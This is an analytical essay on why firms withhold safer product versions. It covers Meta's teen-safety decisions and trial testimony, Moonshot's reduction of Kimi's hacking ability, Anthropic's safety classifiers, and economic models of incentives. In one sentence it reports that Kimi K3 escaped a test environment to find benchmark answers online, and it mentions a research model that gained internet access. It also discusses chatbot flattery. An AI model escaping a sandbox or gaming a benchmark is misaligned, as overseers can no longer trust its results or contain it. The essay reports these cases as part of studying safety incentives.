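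Meta considered the proposal again that August. Its policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team recommended waiting, because it expected 2.2% fewer teenagers to use the product daily in five years. Meta did not launch the change that year because, according to one internal document, "the growth impact was too high".

The districts' lawyers multiply the 5.4 million interactions by 365 and conclude that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. But they describe the estimate behind that figure only as covering unwanted interactions in direct messages. Some of those messages may have come from other teenagers, and many were probably spam. Even if only one in 100 was an adult approaching a child, that would be almost 20 million approaches in a year.

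In 2021, Meta introduced a partial version. It stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they weren't connected to. It also preselected private accounts for new users under 16 in the United States, who could still choose public ones, but only encouraged existing users under 16 to switch. The Washington Post's *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes the preselected option as a compromise after growth team leaders objected to automatic private accounts. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told the newspaper that eight out of ten young people accepted the private setting in tests, so the compromise probably kept much of the benefit for new users. Meta made private accounts the default for all teenagers in 2024, about five years after the researcher's recommendation.

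In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta accuses plaintiffs' lawyers of citing its documents selectively. It says it has made "countless decisions to keep teens safe that could hurt engagement and growth" and gives private accounts as an example. The 2024 change supports that claim, and the 2021 change supports it to a lesser extent, but neither explains why Meta turned down the proposal in 2020.

Two of Meta's researchers also gave an argument against the change on its merits, writing in April 2020 that limiting contact from strangers would prevent new users from forming some positive connections. According to the brief, leaders had already decided and had asked the researchers for "a story that frames our decision". Another employee wrote that the 2021 version hurt teenage engagement and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", which are Meta's measures of harmful content and behavior.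 Private accounts may protect teenagers less than the researchers expected, or Meta may have weakened the change too much for any benefit to show up in those measures.

If the brief quotes the documents fairly, the August 2020 decision meets all three conditions of the test. Meta had evidence that private accounts were safer, it had estimated the loss, and the only team that opposed the launch did so because of that loss. The Washington Post's source described the same objection two years before the districts filed their brief. This evidence is stronger than the evidence about OpenAI's watermark, because no public document connects OpenAI's user survey to its decision.

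A long delay would prove much less without such documents. Instagram head Adam Mosseri acknowledged in 2018 that "horrible" things could happen in private messages, but Instagram didn't begin blurring nude images in them until April 2024. Firstpost's *Instagram questioned over years-long delay in teen safety measures* (2026) reports his deposition testimony that the company had tried to balance privacy and safety. The emails in that report contain no estimate of lost usage, so the first condition may hold in this case, but the other two remain unproved.

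### Like counts and beauty filters

In 2019, Instagram began testing a version that hid a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. The test, called Project Daisy, was meant to relieve teenagers' anxiety about likes and improve the company's reputation. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper based partly on internal documents, reports that hiding the counts made likes less important to teenagers but reduced revenue and engagement. According to the districts' brief, the losses were 1% of advertising revenue and 0.29% of time spent.

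In 2021, Meta added a setting that let users hide like counts, rather than hiding them by default, and 0.72% of users turned it on. Among young users, 3.48% did so between January 2023 and March 2025. Making the feature optional therefore prevented nearly all of the loss in usage or revenue that a default would have caused, but also nearly all of the benefit.

Zuckerberg saw "something nice" in not counting likes but was not convinced that hiding them for everyone would be positive, and an internal document called for stronger evidence. That caution may have been reasonable, because although researchers had found a statistically significant reduction in how often people compared their likes, the effect may have been small. But staff called the change one of the clearest ways to improve well-being on Instagram, and an internal document described it as "pretty negative to FB metrics". The lost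 revenue probably influenced the decision, though the brief doesn't show whether Meta would have launched the feature without that loss.

Meta faced a similar conflict over beauty filters. In October 2019, it temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and consulted 18 experts. According to the brief, a large majority recommended prohibiting the filters because of their effects on body image and mental health. Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020 but kept the filters out of the gallery where Instagram promotes effects. A senior executive wrote to him that this was the wrong decision given the risks. The executive mentioned a teenage daughter who had been hospitalized twice, partly for body dysmorphia, a disabling preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

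An internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" among the key considerations, because users might go elsewhere if Instagram restricted the filters. The brief does not list the other considerations, so it doesn't show how much growth mattered. Meta's complaint about "cherry-picked quotes" has some merit here. Keeping the filters out of the gallery probably also reduced their use. And if a ban had led teenagers to use the same filters on a rival app, Instagram would have lost users and the ban would have protected fewer people than the experts hoped.

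### Take a Break and Quiet Mode in court

Witnesses testified about two other features in open court, where Meta's lawyers could question them. In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of designing its platforms to hook children and of misleading the public about the dangers.

Take a Break, launched in 2021, suggests that young users pause after a set time on Instagram. Quiet Mode, launched in 2023, silences notifications. At first, users had to turn on both features themselves. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's well-being team, testified that his team wanted Take a Break on by default for younger teenagers but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*.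 He also testified that leaders declined to turn on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports that Volichenko also testified that people feared large declines in the metrics, because several levels of leadership would have to explain them to their superiors. This fear may have been based on a forecast rather than a test. According to the districts' brief, the team could not test Take a Break as a default for new teenage users because leaders considered the change a "one-way door", meaning that reversing it would look bad.

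Few people turned the features on. Internal documents shown to the jury gave adoption rates of 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode. The brief gives much lower rates, 0.45% and 0.26% respectively, and Volichenko testified that about two in every 1,000 teenage users adopted the tools for limiting excessive use. The figures probably cover different dates and groups. For instance, the brief's rate for Quiet Mode is a share of all Instagram users, not just teenagers.

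Mosseri had given a more flattering number in a 2021 blog post, writing that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. At an adoption rate of 1.8%, 180 of every 10,000 teenagers would turn on Take a Break and about 162 would keep it. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few teenagers used the feature, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety* (2026).

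Mosseri testified that the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that he wished Meta had fixed the feature sooner. He called the early numbers "entirely moot" because Meta had turned Take a Break on by default for all teenagers in 2024. He also objected to judging the company by one feature, saying, "There are no silver bullets to problems like this." A lawyer for Colorado pointed out that the states had sued Meta before it changed the default.

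Meta says that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the default restrictions on its teen accounts. This is weak evidence that they like the restrictions, because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them. But it does show how many more users a protection reaches when it is on by default.

Volichenko also conceded to Meta's lawyer that even the low adoption rate meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers had adopted the tool, which implies that Instagram had at least 100 million teenage users. When the lawyer asked whether a communication about the tool had been a sham, Volichenko replied, "No, it was accurate," and said that the team had met its goal but that the goal was too modest. This testimony helps Meta against the charge of deception, which was central to the trial, but doesn't affect his account of why the feature stayed optional.

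It is unclear whether Take a Break would have done much good as a default. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, called it "designed to fail", partly because users could snooze the reminder. It would also never appear to someone who opened Instagram 50 times a day for a few minutes at a time. But if managers expected the default to reduce usage substantially, they must have expected many teenagers to respond to it.

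Volichenko's testimony is the strongest evidence about motive in any of the Instagram cases. He testified under oath, under subpoena and without pay, and he stood by his explanation when Meta's lawyer questioned him. But he didn't make the decision, and he had left the company because he felt its values differed from his. Meta settled a day after Mosseri was questioned, according to Social Media Today, so no court ruled on Volichenko's account.

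Even these records may be incomplete. MLex (2026) reports that jurors at the trial saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were removing safety data about teenagers from material meant for Mosseri and other executives. Mosseri said he had not known about the exchange and that it made sense to check that the information was accurate. If the employees were right, some executives may have made decisions without seeing the evidence that a safer version was needed. The firm would still have had that evidence, but it would be harder to show that the executives knowingly disregarded it.

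### From advertising to subscriptions

Meta has a more direct financial reason to protect usage than a firm that sells subscriptions. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites testimony that advertising on Facebook and Instagram brought in "substantially all" of Meta's revenue in 2024. Béjar told the jury that Meta is "not going to make any money" if users step away from the product, according to *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026).

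A break reminder would cost Instagram advertising revenue, but it could save a chatbot firm money if its flat-fee subscribers still renew, because they cost the firm more the longer they talk. Instagram's records are a better guide to safeguards that make people return less often, because a subscriber who rarely opens an app may cancel. They are also a better guide to chatbots that show advertisements or depend on free users who may later subscribe. OpenAI's 2025 goal for daily active users shows that a firm with millions of subscribers can still care a great deal about visits.

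The growth team's estimate of 2.2% fewer daily teenage users is a poor guide to how much usage a chatbot firm would lose by adopting similar protections, such as limits on teenagers' use of a companion app. When a teenager's Instagram account becomes private, other people have fewer posts to see and accounts to follow, so they may use Instagram less too. Most chatbot conversations are already private, and one user's safeguards have little effect on what others see. The Instagram records also don't establish why Meta refused parental controls for its own AI companions in 2024, though they make it more plausible that Meta wanted to protect usage.

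Defaults would probably matter for Wren too. If Wren offered a less flattering style or a break reminder only as an optional setting, few users would likely find it, and those who most needed it might be the least likely to turn it on. Wren could then truthfully announce a new safeguard even though almost nobody used it.

Chatbot engineers can also use the method behind "P(Bad for the World)". They can reduce the weight that training gives to honesty or caution until retention stops falling, then release the result as an improvement on the previous model, which it may well be. Without internal records, outsiders couldn't know that the firm had tested a safer version.

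## When have AI developers accepted the cost of a safer version?

A list of firms that held back safer versions can't show how often other firms released theirs despite losing usage or revenue. Those releases are also hard to study because developers seldom publish results for the version they didn't ship. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published such results in October 2026.

### Moonshot's less capable hacker

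Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning and other late-stage training. That training also made the model better at breaking into software. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

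Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in, using an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run code it chooses. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%.

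The released model therefore fails twice as often as it would have without the cut, but it is still good at hacking. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new training could have raised that score by about 57 points, and Moonshot gave up 9.5 of them, or a sixth. Maier considers the cut smaller than Moonshot's framing suggests.

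Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its new Kimi model, saying it did not want to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or add safeguards. The reduction meant Moonshot lost a lead on its own test over DeepSeek, a direct competitor whose open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

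Buyers would have seen little sign of a loss in outside tests. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reports results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the firm's cyber skills index, up from 41% for K3 and ahead of a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model at 57%. It rose from 13% to 67% on a test of coding agents and ranked fourth among all models on the firm's general index. Moonshot also charged a third less per token than it had for K3.

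Huxiu's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026) reports complaints from subscribers who used up their allowances within minutes because K3.1 Pro launched helper agents and wrote at length. None of the complaints in the article concerns weaker security skills. K3.1 Pro used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as K3 for the same task, so a task cost roughly 7% to 60% more even with the price cut. Moonshot apologized two days after the launch and restored part of subscribers' allowances.

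This is limited evidence that the cut didn't hurt Moonshot's business. Moonshot never offered customers the version that scored 90.5%, so they could compare K3.1 Pro only with K3 or competitors' models. Security teams looking for flaws in their own software had the most reason to want the stronger version, and they may have bought another model instead.

Moonshot also had its own reasons to look cautious. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had drawn scrutiny for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Huxiu cites foreign press reports that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a listing in Hong Kong. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. The proposal probably didn't prompt Moonshot's decision,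 since the company could hardly have filtered the data and retrained so large a model in a week, but it may have expected something similar. No rule in force is known to have required the cut.

### What Anthropic's filters cost

Anthropic has published more than most developers about what a safeguard costs to run. Its constitutional classifiers are separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, and block material that could help someone make weapons. The company pays to check harmless conversations as well as dangerous ones, and the classifiers block some harmless requests by mistake.

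According to Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed so much computing that it "might not be practical to deploy". By the time of the announcement in February 2025, Anthropic had a revised version that added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

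Anthropic first deployed the filters that May, with Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had significantly reduced mistaken blocks since the research stage. It calls the added computing "moderate" without giving a percentage. Anthropic had used the same word in February for an increase of 23.7%.

The large savings in computing came later. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing of a newer system at about 1% and its refusals of harmless requests at 0.05%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, obtained the 0.05% figure by running the system alongside real traffic. The system screens every conversation with a check that needs very little computing because it reuses calculations Claude has already made while writing its answer. Only suspicious conversations go on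 to a filter that needs more.

Suppose Wren charges each subscriber $20 a month and spends $8 of it on computing. A filter that adds 23.7% to the computing bill costs $1.90 per subscriber each month, nearly a tenth of the subscription price. A filter that adds 1% costs 8 cents. Many managers would question spending $1.90 on a safeguard that hardly any subscriber will notice, but few would object to 8 cents.

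Anthropic waited for the cost of its filters to fall below that of the February prototype before deploying them. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the prototype's costs "limited the deployment viability" of the system. But Anthropic put filters on its best model months before it published the cheap version.

The prototype partly fits the three-part test for holding back. Anthropic had evidence that it blocked misuse, had measured its costs, and had named those costs as an obstacle. But a filter that wrongly refuses many people isn't clearly safer overall, and Anthropic had judged that its models before Opus 4 did not need this level of protection. It hadn't established that Opus 4 needed it either, but it switched the filters on as a precaution while it was still testing the model, accepting the cost before its policy clearly required it to.

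Anthropic also kept the cost down by limiting the filters. At first they covered only biological weapons. Organizations Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions, and the company said it might turn the filters off if it found the model didn't need them.

An average refusal rate can be low even when a filter wrongly blocks many requests from some customers. In the paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that the filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% in a much harder, expert-level test. A company selling to laboratories could therefore lose valuable customers while its overall refusal rate barely changed. The paper's tests suggest that larger filter models make fewer of these mistakes, but they also cost more to run.

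Anthropic accepted a much more visible loss in June 2026, when it blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions. It kept the block for about two months, even though such interventions made some customers want to rely less on Claude.

### A policy against engagement for its own sake

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to use or rely on it more than is good for them. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because the conversations do them good, not because they feel compelled.

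A written policy doesn't show that a firm gave anything up. Better evidence would be an A/B test in which a more engaging Claude kept more users but Anthropic shipped the less engaging one. Anthropic has not published such a test, though it did at least have a test for sycophancy as early as 2022. The policy probably costs Anthropic less than it would cost a companion app, because many of Claude's main users rely on it for coding, and a programmer who wants working software has little use for a chatbot that tries to prolong the conversation.

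### Withheld and paused models

Developers have sometimes accepted a different cost by keeping a whole model off the market. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude in 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In April 2026, it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

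Delaying a release for safety can be very expensive. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first by withholding Claude in 2022, though it couldn't have known in the middle of that year how popular chatbots would become. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in Zou's 2026 survey far more people used ChatGPT than Claude as their main assistant. Nobody can say how much of that gap an earlier release of Claude would have closed.

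These decisions show that a firm will delay a product, but not that it will sell one its customers like less. A delayed model can be just as flattering and engaging when it goes on sale, and customers keep using the current one until then. Daily use doesn't fall, so no manager has to explain a decline. But a less flattering model does worse than the old one in the A/B test and may keep losing users for as long as it is on sale.

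A firm could readily agree to pause a release and still refuse a safer version, because the pause costs it money once and the safer version costs it money every month. Suppose Wren charges $20 a month, gains 5,000 subscribers a month and loses 5% of its subscribers a month, which keeps the total at 100,000. A 12-day pause that postpones a model worth an extra $200,000 a month costs Wren about $80,000. A safer version that raises the rate of cancellations to 6% a month eventually reduces the total to about 83,000 subscribers, and Wren then earns $333,000 less every month.

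Fable 5, the restricted public version of Mythos 5, falls between the two because Anthropic knowingly sold a product that was less useful to some customers.

### Small or compelled?

A skeptic would say that AI firms accept the cost of a safer version only when it is small or when someone forces them to. The main cases differ in how large the cost was, whether someone forced the firm to accept it, and whether the firm could use the safeguard to sell its product.

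| Decision | Size of the cost | Law or scandal | Marketable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot trims Kimi's hacking skills | Small: 9.5 points on one test | Under scrutiny, but no known legal order | Yes, and Moonshot announced it at launch |
| Anthropic deploys filters, 2025 | Moderate: more computing and some refusals | Neither; its own policy | Partly, to cautious employers and governments |
| Anthropic blocks most biology questions, 2026 | Large for some customers | Neither is known | Hardly, since customers objected |
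| OpenAI makes GPT-5 the default, 2025 | Unknown, but many users protested | Growing concern about flattery | Yes, as a more capable model |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, 2025 | Under 10% of users by stated age | Lawsuits and an FTC inquiry | To parents, but not to teenagers |
| Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, 2026 | Unknown | EU law, which did not apply elsewhere | Not to people who pass the text off as their own |

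Moonshot and Character.AI fit the skeptic's account well. Moonshot gave up a little performance on a skill that most of its customers don't buy the model for. Character.AI gave up far more, but only after families had sued and regulators had begun asking questions.

Anthropic's watermark fits less well, because the company could have limited it to Europe, as OpenAI did. But one worldwide system may be simpler to run, and no public data shows that Anthropic expected to lose users.

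The 2025 filters are harder for the skeptic to explain. If the added computing was anywhere near 23.7%, it was a substantial expense, and Anthropic cited its own policy as the reason, not a law. The decision was probably not entirely selfless, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer and a biological attack planned with Claude's help could ruin the company. But a skeptic who counts any benefit to a firm's reputation as compulsion has changed the claim into one that no decision could disprove.

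The biology block is the best counterexample. It made a new flagship model worse for paying customers, who noticed, and no known law required it. The example still holds after Anthropic narrowed the block in August, because the company kept blocking dangerous requests and mostly stopped blocking only those it had blocked by mistake. But the original block was brief, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have accepted the same losses for years.

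OpenAI's record is mixed. It made the less flattering GPT-5 the default, perhaps without foreseeing the protests, but soon restored subscribers' access to GPT-4o. It retired GPT-4o only when doing so would probably hurt usage or revenue less.

The case that would most clearly refute the skeptic is a firm that sees retention fall in its own A/B test, ships the safer version without outside pressure and keeps it. None of these cases fits that description. The best-documented voluntary sacrifices concern weapons and hacking. Most customers never ask for help with either, so a precise safeguard takes little away from them, and even the costly biology block became tolerable once Anthropic made it more precise. Better engineering can't solve flattery or emotional attachment in the same way, because the harmful quality may be the one many people enjoy.

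Some sacrifices may also go unreported. Moonshot had a reason to publicize its restraint about hacking, because governments and investors were paying attention. A firm that loses 1% of its daily users after making its chatbot less flattering has little reason to tell investors how many users it lost or show competitors how to attract them.

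## Why would a firm hold back a change that is good for its users?

A firm usually gains from improving its product, because customers pay more for it or keep it longer. A safer version may not bring that gain, because some of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people who aren't customers, and customers may not notice the rest until long after they have chosen a chatbot. Economists have studied both problems in other industries for decades and shown how pay, investors and rivals can make them worse.

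### A release rule

Suppose Wren can put a dollar value, *H*, on the harm that a safer version would prevent in a year. Let *s* be the share of that harm that Wren itself would pay for through canceled subscriptions, lawsuits and a worse reputation, and let *C* be the safety cost. A firm that cares only about profit ships the safer version if *sH* is greater than *C*.

Suppose a safer version of Wren's product would prevent $10 million of harm and cost Wren $2 million. Wren ships it only if *s*, the share of the harm it would have to pay for, is above 20%. If *s* is 5%, the safer version saves Wren only $500,000, so Wren holds it back. If *s* is 30%, it saves Wren $3 million, so Wren ships it.

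The share that Wren doesn't bear is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, which isn't part of the developer's expenses. When the harm falls on users, *s* should be higher, but only if they recognize the harm and blame the chatbot for it. Someone who loses a friend after a chatbot took their side in a quarrel may do neither.

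The rule can also lead a firm to weaken a change. Suppose Wren could ship a milder version that prevents $4 million of harm and costs $300,000. If *s* is 10%, the full version loses Wren $1 million and the milder one gains it $100,000, so Wren ships the milder one. If *s* is 30%, the full version gains Wren $1 million and the milder one $900,000.

A firm that follows this rule can be right to hold back. If users enjoyed what the safer version takes away, their lost enjoyment counts against the change. But some of Wren's lost revenue would go to a rival, which is a loss to Wren and not to society. In practice, managers also can't calculate *H* with any confidence, so they have to weigh a fairly precise figure for lost usage, from an A/B test, against a guess about harm.

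### When buyers cannot see safety

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that good products can disappear from a market if buyers can't tell them from bad ones. His example was used cars, but the argument also applies to chatbots.

Suppose half of all chatbots have a certain safeguard. Buyers would pay $24 a month for a chatbot they knew had it and $18 for one they knew did not. They can't tell which is which, so they pay $21 for either. The safeguard costs $4 per subscriber, less than the $6 it is worth to them. But a firm that drops it saves $4 and can still charge about $21, because one firm's choice hardly changes what buyers expect from chatbots in general. As more firms drop the safeguard, the price falls toward $18, until no firm offers it even though every buyer would have paid for it.

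The most direct reason a firm might hold back a change that is good for its users is that they can't see how safe the product is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews the economics of product safety, reports that firms tend to fall further below the efficient level of care the less buyers can see of a product's safety. When buyers can see it and can easily switch brands, firms may compete on safety and even spend more on it than it is worth.

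The evidence from real markets is less clear. Some studies in the review found that making firms more liable for accidents had little or no effect on product safety. Greater liability should make products safer if firms neglect safety because buyers can't see it. But the liability may have been too weak to matter, or the firms may already have been careful for other reasons.

Chatbot users can see some kinds of safety better than others. They notice a refusal immediately, and regular users may gradually learn how often a chatbot invents facts. They are much less likely to discover that it flatters them, since participants in Cheng's experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better.

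### When customers prefer the less safe product

Sometimes customers can see the safeguard and want to avoid it. New York requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. A garage that fails a polluting car protects people who would breathe the exhaust, but it annoys the owner, who can take next year's test and any repairs elsewhere.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars had failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete on price.

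Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after the team adjusted for the neighborhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor led garages to pass slightly more than one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

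Crowded areas might have had better mechanics or better-kept cars, but several comparisons suggest that garages were competing for customers:

- Sites that tested only their own fleets, such as those of city governments and universities, did not become more lenient when they had neighbors.
- The effect was concentrated in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, which the testing rules made easier to pass fraudulently.
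- Competition made almost no difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely than others to switch garages when competitors were nearby.
- New garages responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones.

Like a failed emissions test, a chatbot's refusal may protect a stranger while annoying the customer. Kireyev and Vitorino's model of the chatbot market also implies that some of the customers a strict firm turns away go to more permissive firms. But the comparison with emissions tests probably exaggerates the pressure on AI firms to be lenient, since they can also compete on price and the quality of their answers. A more lenient chatbot may also simply make fewer mistaken refusals.

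Less competition would not necessarily help, since rivals can agree to keep their standards lax. Three German carmakers, for example, coordinated to limit the size of the exhaust-cleaning fluid tanks in their diesel cars. Smaller tanks left more trunk space, which buyers value, but meant more pollution.

### Measured and unmeasured work

How a firm rewards its employees is also part of the explanation, along with customers and rivals. Employees may want a safer product and still neglect it if the firm rewards them for something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strongly an employer should reward one task when it can't measure another.

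Their model has a *principal*, here the firm, and an *agent*, here an employee who divides effort between two tasks. Suppose the firm can measure work that raises engagement but not work that makes the chatbot safer. It pays a fixed salary plus an amount *α* for each unit of measured performance. If the employee does some of both kinds of work, the best value of *α* for the firm and the employee together is

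*α* = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The symbols mean:

- B₁ and B₂: the value to the firm of one more unit of work on engagement and on safety.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂: how quickly each kind of work becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it.
- C₁₂: how much more burdensome each kind of work becomes when the employee does more of the other. It is positive if the two compete for the same time and attention.
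- r and σ²: how much the employee dislikes risk, and how much luck affects the measured result.

The formula's denominator reduces the reward when luck plays a large part, because employees dislike pay that depends on luck. The numerator accounts for the conflict between the tasks. Suppose luck plays no part, another unit of engagement work is worth $10 to Wren, and another unit of safety work is worth $8. Let C₁₁ and C₂₂ both be 2 and C₁₂ be 1. The best reward is then 10 − 8 × ½, or $6 per unit.

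If the tasks didn't compete, C₁₂ would be zero and Wren should pay the full $10. It should pay less here because each extra dollar adds two thirds of a unit of engagement work but reduces safety work by a third of a unit. If Wren paid $10, it would get about 1.3 fewer units of safety work than if it paid $6. If another unit of safety work were worth $20, the best reward for engagement would be zero, even though Wren could measure engagement perfectly.

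Everyone in this example may value safety, but the employee puts extra hours into engagement instead because only engagement is rewarded. In the model, people do some unmeasured work anyway because they enjoy it or take pride in it, as teachers encourage curiosity without extra pay. Without that motivation, cutting the reward for engagement would not produce any safety work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an agent who can divide a single pool of attention between tasks as they like. A homeowner may want a contractor to work carefully and finish on time, but may be able to measure only the finishing date. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all their attention into finishing on time. If careful work is essential, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price.

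Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies showing that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. They also note that McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. Their model predicts this difference because franchisees own the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason to protect it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. These studies support the model's account of pay, but they don't show that rewards for engagement make products less safe.

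Volichenko's testimony about Instagram is more relevant. Employees who protect usage avoid having to explain a fall in the metrics to their superiors, which is a reward even if nobody's bonus depends on usage. No public record shows how much bonuses or promotions at AI developers depend on usage.

One remedy in the model is to give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that rewards for one don't draw effort from the other. OpenAI partly did this in 2025 by putting different people in charge of ChatGPT and of safety systems. But the conflict remains at the launch review, where the firm must make one decision about both. There the firm can use a rule instead of a reward. After the HH update, for example, OpenAI promised that testers' concerns could block a launch even if A/B results were good.

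### Pressure from investors

Investors can distort a whole firm's priorities in a similar way. Aghion and Stein (2008) describe the choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem and study how that choice interacts with the way the stock market judges firms.

Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers may sacrifice later earnings to raise current ones, even when investors aren't fooled. Many economists had doubted that investors could make managers short-sighted, because a rational market should see through inflated earnings. But investors use this year's earnings to predict later ones, and a manager can raise this year's earnings by skipping an investment that outsiders can't see, such as extra staff to look after clients. The firm then earns less next year.

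Suppose investors discount future earnings at 10% a year and expect half of any surprise in this year's earnings to last. An extra dollar of earnings then raises the stock's value by $5 (0.5/0.1). A manager who is about to sell 10% of their shares gains 50 cents from the higher price on top of the dollar itself, and bears only 90% of next year's loss. By Stein's formula, this manager keeps skipping investments until the last extra dollar today costs the firm $1.83 next year, whereas a manager who ignored the stock price would stop at $1.10.

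Investors expect managers to inflate earnings, so they discount the earnings that firms report. They apply the same discount when a manager doesn't inflate earnings, which lowers the firm's stock price. Each manager therefore has a reason to inflate earnings, even though everyone would be better off if none did.

Stein expected start-ups to feel less of this pressure because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. Investors in a young AI firm may watch its number of users instead, and the same reasoning applies to any number they use to forecast. Investors can see a fall in usage more easily than the harm a less flattering chatbot prevents. The pressure also grows when a firm has to sell new stock to pay for its plans.

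Many executives say their companies would make such decisions. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. Asked what their company might do if it were about to miss an earnings target, 80% said it would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. 55% said it would delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value, and this rose to 72% among executives at technology firms.

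The survey also described a project with a 16% return at a firm whose capital cost 12%. On average, the executives put the chance that their company would accept the project at 80% if earnings would still meet analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the project would leave earnings ten cents a share short. More than three quarters said that managers' concern for their own reputations helped explain the desire to meet targets, and interviews suggested that careers mattered more than bonuses.

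Only about 10% of the executives approached took part in the survey, and their answers may differ from what they do. Most respondents thought they were making the right choice, because a missed forecast can cause an expensive panic among investors. The questions were about projects and spending in general, not safety.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether workers get hurt when firms are under this pressure. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they matched US workplace injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the finances of 868 firms. The firms most likely to have strained to meet analysts' forecasts were those that met them exactly or beat them by no more than two cents a share. These firms had a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.69 at other firms.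 In their own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12%.

Among firms that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where each worker produced more and where the firm had cut discretionary spending. A surge in orders could explain the first pattern, since it might both tire workers and lift earnings to the forecast, but it explains the spending cuts less well. The link between just meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised insurance premiums more, and at firms that relied on government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. This fits the release rule, because the firm paid for more of the harm in each of these settings.

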